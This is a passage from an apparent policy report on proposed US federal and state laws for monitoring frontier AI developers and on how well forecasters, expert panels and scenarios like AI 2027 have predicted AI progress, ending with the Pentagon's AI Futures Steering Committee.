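Parts of the June draft are compulsory for frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The draft defines frontier developers as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $50 million in revenue the year before. "Large" frontier developers are those with over $500 million in revenue.

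A large frontier developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. These are risks that certain dangerous uses or behaviour of a model could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, a frontier developer would also publish its risk assessments and their results. It could redact trade secrets or security information, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the removed text for five years.

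Developers would report critical safety incidents to the centre within 15 days, such as stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model. Private auditors licensed by the centre would check compliance, an arrangement similar to the licensed regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

The listed contents of these reports do not include the share of research that AI does. A company might discuss this share under internal risks, but could comply without giving a number.

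### Eleven bills and a smaller budget

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the package into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bills sent to the House Science Committee cleared it during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

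The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is the bill for the centre. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June, with the Whitesides amendment on trends in autonomous AI research. The bill would direct the centre to measure the risks of frontier systems and work with institutes abroad, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), one of its sponsors.

Roll Call reported that the bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, down from $100 million a year in the draft. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure and would work on it later.

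Even $20 million would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations, and for 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million.

The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on July 23. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill keeps the published frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. According to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks and could later raise the thresholds that decide which companies are covered. The requirements may be the easiest place to add a standard measure of AI research automation, since officials could revise it without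 a new law.

The U.S. Senate bill *S. 3952* (2026) would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools. Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced it in February.

Groups outside Congress also support the general idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, released a disclosure framework in October, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national centre. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the government to see more of automated AI research. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI that measures recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The same plan would turn recent state AI laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own, so OpenAI would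 get something in return for being measured.

### State laws and who reports what

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. California's law, SB 53, was enacted about a year ago. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it requires reports on new models and serious incidents. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

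The public already gets much of what the FRONTIER Act would require, because people anywhere can read a framework published for California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

| Source of the duty | Who reports | What | To whom | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers that sign a testing agreement | How far AI did the work behind the tested model | NIST, on request | Not required |
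| June draft, frameworks | Large frontier developers | How they manage catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| June draft, model reports | Frontier developers | Risk assessments and results for each new model | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| June draft, incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The centre, and states that opt in | No |
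| June draft, annual report | The centre | AI trends, foreign competition, expected capabilities | Two congressional committees | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, frameworks | Large frontier developers | How they manage catastrophic risk | The public | Yes |
| California's SB 53, frameworks | Large frontier developers | How they manage catastrophic risk | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| California's SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | A state office | No |

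Only one duty in the table directly concerns how much AI research AI systems are doing, and it is also the only one a company can avoid by declining to sign an agreement.

### The centre in November 2026

These bills would give new work to an organisation that has about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget and no permanent head. According to an Associated Press report of November 8, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

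It isn't clear who decided that the centre would stop publishing its research. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the order came from the White House, and says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Associated Press doesn't say who made the decision.

Two former officials described the new informal reporting line to a White House office. President Trump has meanwhile set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which explains the centre's new name, CAISSI.)

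Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency she hopes nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will carry out policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks the administration is turning model safety into a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

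The argument in favour is that officials closer to the president could have more influence and money than a small office deep inside the Commerce Department. The June draft reflects similar reasoning, since it would let the centre send assessments directly to the National Security Council and would include the centre in White House discussions of AI policy.

The defence is partly right, since even a good measurement is of little use if no decision-maker reads it. However, a centre can send its results to the White House without having to get permission before releasing them to anyone else. The June draft would formalise the centre's access to the White House and keep the centre under a director with a published list of duties. An informal arrangement leaves no record of what anyone asked the centre to change or leave out.

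Independence matters especially for an indicator because the government has a stake in the result. An administration that has promised not to slow AI down might prefer a low figure for research automation, while one that wants new powers might prefer a high one. If the centre publishes on a fixed schedule with a fixed method, people will notice when a number is late or the method changes. If it publishes only when officials agree, outsiders can't tell whether officials withheld a result because it was dangerous to release or because it was embarrassing.

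Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed evaluation of how a model attacks power stations could help an attacker, so the centre might have to classify it. That reason hardly applies to a yearly estimate of how much research AI does across the industry. But neither the Monitoring Act nor the June draft requires the centre to publish its evaluations or trend assessments, so either could pass without the public seeing the results.

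The June draft would let the centre charge large developers and auditors fees and spend the money without waiting for Congress. This would protect the centre from budget cuts but make it partly dependent on the companies it measures. A fee set by law and owed regardless of the centre's findings would reduce that problem.

### Objections

One objection to the Monitoring Act is that companies could choose flattering numbers. Evaluators can ask for a metric that a company keeps, but they may not know which other metrics exist. Requiring a description of the method helps, as does the test of autonomous research, because the company doesn't control its result. Biased figures can still show a trend if the bias stays constant, just as multiplying every time horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time. But the bias probably wouldn't stay constant, because companies would have more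 reason to distort their answers as the true figures became more alarming.

The June draft would forbid developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in their public reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Applying the same rule to what developers tell evaluators would be a simple improvement to the Monitoring Act. The rule still might not cover a statement like Anthropic's in August, which was consistent with the company's own estimate but made that estimate seem lower than it was.

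Companies also object that the figures are trade secrets. The June draft's confidentiality rules mostly address this, and freedom-of-information law already exempts trade secrets. The centre could publish a range for the whole industry and keep each company's figure private. This would need care because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and if just two companies contributed to an average, each could work out the other's figure.

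Pre-emption of state laws is the most contested part of the package. The June draft would block state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office told Saxena that the ban would cover AB 2013, and that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft might pre-empt all three safety laws.

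Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, argues that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. A single national standard would also make companies' reports easier to compare. So far, though, only the states' reports exist. The June draft gives developers a year after it becomes law to publish their frameworks. If pre-emption took effect sooner, the public could temporarily have less information than it does today. The Monitoring Act would not pre-empt state laws, so Congress could pass it without settling this dispute.

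Doubts about officials' competence are a stronger argument against early AI safety rules than against measuring AI progress, because officials who had followed the data for two years should be better at writing rules. Some people still see a federal monitoring programme as one more bureaucracy, run by officials who don't understand the technology. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* accepts that the country now relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs" as research becomes automated, but opposes imposing safety standards yet because policymakers probably couldn't design good ones.

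Collecting the data could also take few people. Repeating METR's work at Anthropic (two and a half people for eleven weeks) twice a year at five companies would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six full-time staff. Even if security and legal work tripled the staff needed, a centre with $20 million could probably afford them. The bigger risk is that the centre would neglect monitoring in favour of its 26 other duties in the June draft, which range from detecting synthetic content to studying the hardware supply chain.

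Emma Hatheway makes the opposite complaint in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), arguing that this kind of review is too weak because examining a model "without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". The Monitoring Act is open to this criticism, because no result would oblige anyone to act. Its sponsors could answer that Congress can't choose a sensible threshold for action before it has seen the results. That is reasonable for a first law, but companies and officials would need to know when Congress planned to return to the question.

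### After the November elections

Any of these bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and repeat the committee stage, including for the bill that passed it 29 to none. In September, Obernolte hoped for a FRONTIER Act hearing in November and said the pieces of the package could be combined into one bill for a House vote in December.

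Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, counts at least 250 Democratic seats out of 435 in the new House and 56 out of 100 in the new Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he still expects a strong AI law to be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

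Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could attract large majorities in both parties, possibly including mandatory incident reporting to Congress and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Monitoring Act also looks like a good candidate, since it has a sponsor from each party, costs little and puts no duty on companies that don't take part. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the Monitoring Act has none. The features that make it easy to pass also limit what it would reveal, so supporters of compulsory reporting will have to decide whether it would be a useful first step or an excuse to stop there.

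Members of Congress could also attach a monitoring duty to a bill that must pass, such as one that funds the government. Appropriations could matter more to the centre than any of the new mandates, because lawmakers could use a spending bill that the president would find politically hard to veto to raise the centre's budget and require it to publish again.

Congress can also investigate AI progress without passing a law. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of members from both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research. Congress can set up such a committee by a resolution that doesn't need the president's signature. With subpoena power, the committee could demand the figures that the Monitoring Act would only let evaluators request, though its members would need technical staff to interpret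 them.

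## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Even if a congressional committee got every figure it asked for on what AI systems can do now, it would still have to judge what they will do by the time a law takes effect. Politicians usually make that judgement without stating a probability. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in a 2025 speech that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it the following year. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote the speech in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* to show how openly senior officials now talk about short timescales.

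Von der Leyen moved the date by more than 20 years, but she gave no probability for either date and didn't define "approach human reasoning", so neither prediction can be scored. Forecasting researchers claim that people predict better than they would by unaided judgement if they state probabilities for precise questions and see their scores afterwards. They have tested this in geopolitics for about forty years, and there is now a smaller record of tests for AI.

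### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

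Suppose a minister asks two advisers about five possible events in the coming year:

| Event | Adviser A | Adviser B | Happened? | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a set cyber test | 95% | 80% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| A leading benchmark saturates | 95% | 70% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A developer delays its next model | 95% | 60% | No | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
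| AI companies' revenue doubles | 95% | 70% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A new company reaches the frontier | 5% | 20% | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.18** | **0.12** |

Both advisers favored the correct outcome on four of the five questions. B has the better score because A was nearly certain about the one they both got wrong. But if the developer had delayed its model, A would have scored 0.0025 and B 0.084. Five questions are too few to tell whether an adviser is good or lucky, so serious tournaments ask hundreds.

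Advisers can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If B thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 100% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.30. (Some tournaments use Brier's original version, which adds the errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives scores twice as high.)

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration alone isn't much use to a minister. If one in five of the dangers on a list materialises each year, an adviser who gives every danger a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the minister decide which one to prepare for first.

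Combining forecasts usually helps. Suppose three advisers give an event a 50%, 70% and 90% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, so whenever advisers disagree, their average forecast scores better than the average adviser, whether or not the event happens. It may not beat the best adviser, but nobody knows in advance who that is. But averaging can't remove an error that all the advisers share, and shared errors have been common in AI forecasting.

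### The evidence from geopolitics

Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political experts in the 1980s. By 2003 he had about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

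IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, then paid for a much larger test. From 2011 to 2015, its ACE tournament included about 500 questions on world events, most of which resolved within a year. Five research teams competed at first. Each recruited its own forecasters and submitted their combined probabilities, which IARPA compared with those of a control group.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to test what improved their forecasts. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people did better in teams than alone. By Tetlock's account, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The best volunteers became known as superforecasters. METR's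 *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) defines them as people who ranked in the top 2% in one of ACE's four years or forecast with high accuracy on the public site Good Judgment Open.

The most famous claim about the tournament is also disputed. In 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. But the analysts had used an internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, while the Good Judgment Project had combined its volunteers' answers with a tuned algorithm. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that the method of combining forecasts explained part of the gap. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, which is still impressive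 because they had only public information.

Several government programmes followed or ran alongside the tournament. The US intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020. That year CSET started Foretell, a public platform for forecasts on technology and security, which later became INFER and moved to the research organisation RAND. The British government opened an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later The Economist reported that 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it.

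Officials have taken part in forecasting exercises but seem to have made little use of the results. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed US national security professionals about why the intelligence agencies had not built crowd forecasts into their regular reporting. The main obstacles, none of which more accurate forecasts would remove, were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what forecasting platforms could do.

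Forecasting is getting cheaper because AI systems can now do some of it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. A ministry could have a model forecast thousands of questions and save its human panel for the hardest ones.

### Superforecasters underestimate AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 have been resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On those 38, the superforecasters lost their edge and were about as accurate as the experts.

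Both groups underestimated AI progress. They forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, and experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The corresponding squared errors are 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

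The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated by a factor of 30 or more the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be capturing from the air.

The most worrying finding for a government is that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: assume nothing changes, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. A ministry should therefore extrapolate the trend first, then check whether a panel improves on it. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Extrapolation also can't predict when a trend will break, and for time horizons the result depends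 heavily on which years are included.

### The expert panel's record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since mid-2025. AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters answer new questions every month, and so does a sample of the public. The institute publishes the forecasts and an analysis of the reasons behind them, but government officials don't have to respond.

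The panel's best-known forecast is 2050, the median expert's date for AGI if it arrives this century. The spread around that median is wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement among experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

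The short-range questions are easier to check. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks, after the survey had closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. But there were only 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% means solving five, and the leading models had already solved three between them.

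The time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 also look too low, since a new model had almost reached the experts' year-end median before the survey closed. The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. They expected time horizons to grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, which is about 1.2 doublings in at least three years. At the slowest of METR's published trends, that growth would take eight months. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts this time, with a median of 2028 for eight hours, while the public said 2037.

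Panellists have rightly raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040. The institute asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Even a good panel's forecasts can be hard to interpret if the question is badly designed. In one early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. An answer of 25% for "rapid" could mean that a panellist saw a one-in-four chance that everybody would choose it, or was nearly certain that a quarter of the panel would. After critics objected that such answers are not probabilities of the scenarios themselves,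 the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Who was too fast

Forecasts by people who expect AGI soon have also been checked against outcomes. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the respondents' median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but much less accurate on AI's real-world effects.

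They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. The weapons question was probably the most important in the survey for a government, and the median forecaster wrongly thought an increase was unlikely.

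*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, was more aggressive. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and makes many specific predictions. For mid-2025, it predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) cites 82% for Anthropic's best model that September. Over 2025 as a whole, progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). At that rate, progress predicted to take two years would take about three.

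The project that wrote the scenario also graded it. It deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number, but some of the grades depend on its own estimates. Someone who appears to be one of the graders commented on Second Thoughts that a low grade for how much AI speeds up research came mostly from a change in their estimate of the absolute level of that speedup, and that company revenue is ahead of the scenario.

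| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Too slow or too fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Maths Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% likely | Happened | Too slow |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Maths Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% likely | Happened | Too slow |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Hard coding problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
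| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | Quantitative measures overall | Full pace | About 65% of it | Too fast |

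Forecasters with a strong general record tended to underestimate AI progress, while a deliberately fast scenario overestimated progress on most measures but underestimated revenue. A government that relied on only one of these sources would inherit its bias. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

### Metaculus and the moving date

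Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has a longer record. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from it in 2019, and 69 had been resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. About 70% of the final predictions beat a maximally uncertain guess. The average score was well below the site's usual level, which suggests AI is harder to forecast than most subjects, though these particular questions may have been harder.

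In 2020, the Metaculus forecast put the first general AI system roughly fifty years away. By early 2025 the forecast had moved up to the early 2030s, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her own next revision, so years of movement towards earlier dates suggest that the crowd was slow to react to new evidence, though they could also reflect a run of real surprises.

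Kokotajlo has moved his dates both later and earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time because of METR's new data, so an error in METR's series would carry over into his forecast. A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again.

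The dates in the table below look like answers to one question, but each refers to a different milestone:

| Source | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | 2050 (experts' median, if before 2100) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a long conversation test, exams and coding problems, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
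| Kokotajlo and Lifland, "automated coder" | AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| AI Digest survey, "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, apparently including physical ones | 2030 (median) |
| Negele and colleagues, "AGI" | AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier |

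Negele and colleagues require AGI to do only "most" useful cognitive work, a weaker requirement than the panel's, and an automated coder could exist long before AGI under either definition. But definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecast dates, because the AI Digest respondents set perhaps the hardest test and still gave one of the earliest dates.

### Forecasting a faster pace of research

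In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried out questions about AI research automation on eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The answer would be yes if "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

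The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. Both groups then answered again on the assumption that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Very good scores on METR's existing day-long research tasks would have told both groups little, since many already expected them. For a government deciding which tests to fund, this is useful to know, because it points to month-long research projects as the evidence most likely to settle the argument. (METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast used a capability index, so it doesn't answer the question.)

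The groups still disagreed widely about what would happen next. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Most experts thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow the effects. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

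### Would the US government build it?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used forecasting on a question that officials might ask. If an American project is the first to build an AI system that makes AI research ten times as fast, and does so by 2035, will the government be in charge of the project? The government would count as in charge only if it decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model.

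*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in which IAPS used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). This variant of the Delphi method has experts revise their answers over several rounds but doesn't push them towards a consensus. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy first gave probabilities and reasons on their own, then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms. They looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements, and gave final forecasts, which IAPS averaged.

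The historical data covered 35 American innovations, sorted into five reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the new case in some way. The government had led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies, and 23% of notable AI developments. A statistical tool that treated the classes as equally informative gave a 59% chance that the government would lead development of the new system, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

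The group's final average was 34%. Policy experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%, and the average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but usually not by much, and those with high initial estimates still had high ones at the end. Participants thought the government would probably prefer to support private companies, and might move too slowly to take charge in time.

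The breakdown of the 34% is probably more useful to an official than the total. The group gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% to a contract with one company, and 4% to a government laboratory. It gave 4% to the government taking over a company partway through and 3% to legally compelling one. Planning only for nationalisation would therefore mean preparing for one of the least likely versions. If the government did lead, the group put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46%.

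IAPS recommends preparing for both government-led and private development. Someone could have reached that advice without a workshop, but the forecasts are too high to treat either possibility as negligible. The forecasts assume that such a system is built by 2035. The workshop didn't ask how likely that is, so 34% is not the overall probability that the government will build one.

### Objections to relying on forecasts

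The most serious problem with using forecasts for AI policy is that very few long-range questions have been resolved. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly closed within a year. IAPS cites one study that supports their accuracy over longer periods, but it covered only things that change slowly, and AI changes quickly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concedes that tournaments are a poor fit for extreme risks, where feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

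One way to judge long-range forecasts is to score people on short-range questions and trust the most accurate on long-range ones. The 2022 tournament gives little support for this, because accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. For now, it is better to ask about intermediate steps, as METR did with month-long research projects, so that officials can tell within a year or two which view is proving more accurate. Relying on intuition instead would not solve the shortage of long-range evidence, and it would leave no record to learn from.

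The lack of a settled reference class is also hard to overcome. IAPS's megaprojects and its past AI developments lead to very different answers, and no statistical test can determine which the new system resembles more. Forecasters can at least write down which comparison they used and how much weight they gave it. A witness at a hearing who compares AI to the atomic bomb has also chosen a reference class, usually without mentioning the others. But stating the choice doesn't make it correct, so officials should treat a forecast as weaker when it depends mainly on one comparison.

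Forecasters also lack inside information. Most panellists see a model months after its developer does, so an employee who had seen Anthropic's Mythos in testing could have forecast time horizons better than the panel without any forecasting skill. The IARPA tournament suggests that secret information helps forecasters less than people assume, but its questions were about world events, which newspapers cover far more than they cover what happens inside AI companies.

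But insiders have biases too, and Kokotajlo says he gives only limited weight to company researchers who expect automated research even sooner than he does. A government could ask companies for confidential forecasts of their next models' scores and check them against the actual scores when the models are released. It could also give a few forecasters with security clearance the companies' internal figures, then compare their Brier scores with those of a panel that used only public sources. Within a year or so, officials would have some idea of how much the inside information helped.

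## Forecasts written into official duties: the Pentagon committee and the EU code

People join forecasting panels voluntarily, and officials can ignore their predictions, but two recent measures make looking ahead a duty. A US defence law requires senior Pentagon officials to study where AI is heading, and an EU code of practice has AI developers estimate when their own models will become more dangerous.

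### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and members attach many kinds of measures to it because it is one of the few bills that have to pass. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026.

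The law puts the holders of 13 posts on the committee, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from regional innovation centres.

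The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It must also analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new chip designs. It has to assess how adversaries will use AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop ways to counter them. Finally, it has to study how advanced AI would affect commanders and plan how the department can adopt it while people remain able to override it.

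The deputy secretary must send the findings to the congressional defence committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part.

The idea came from *S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2025. House and Senate negotiators put a revised version into the compromise defence bill that December, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported.

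| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AGI Steering Committee | AI Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Direction of the technology | "Current trajectory" | "Forecasted trajectory", over several time periods |
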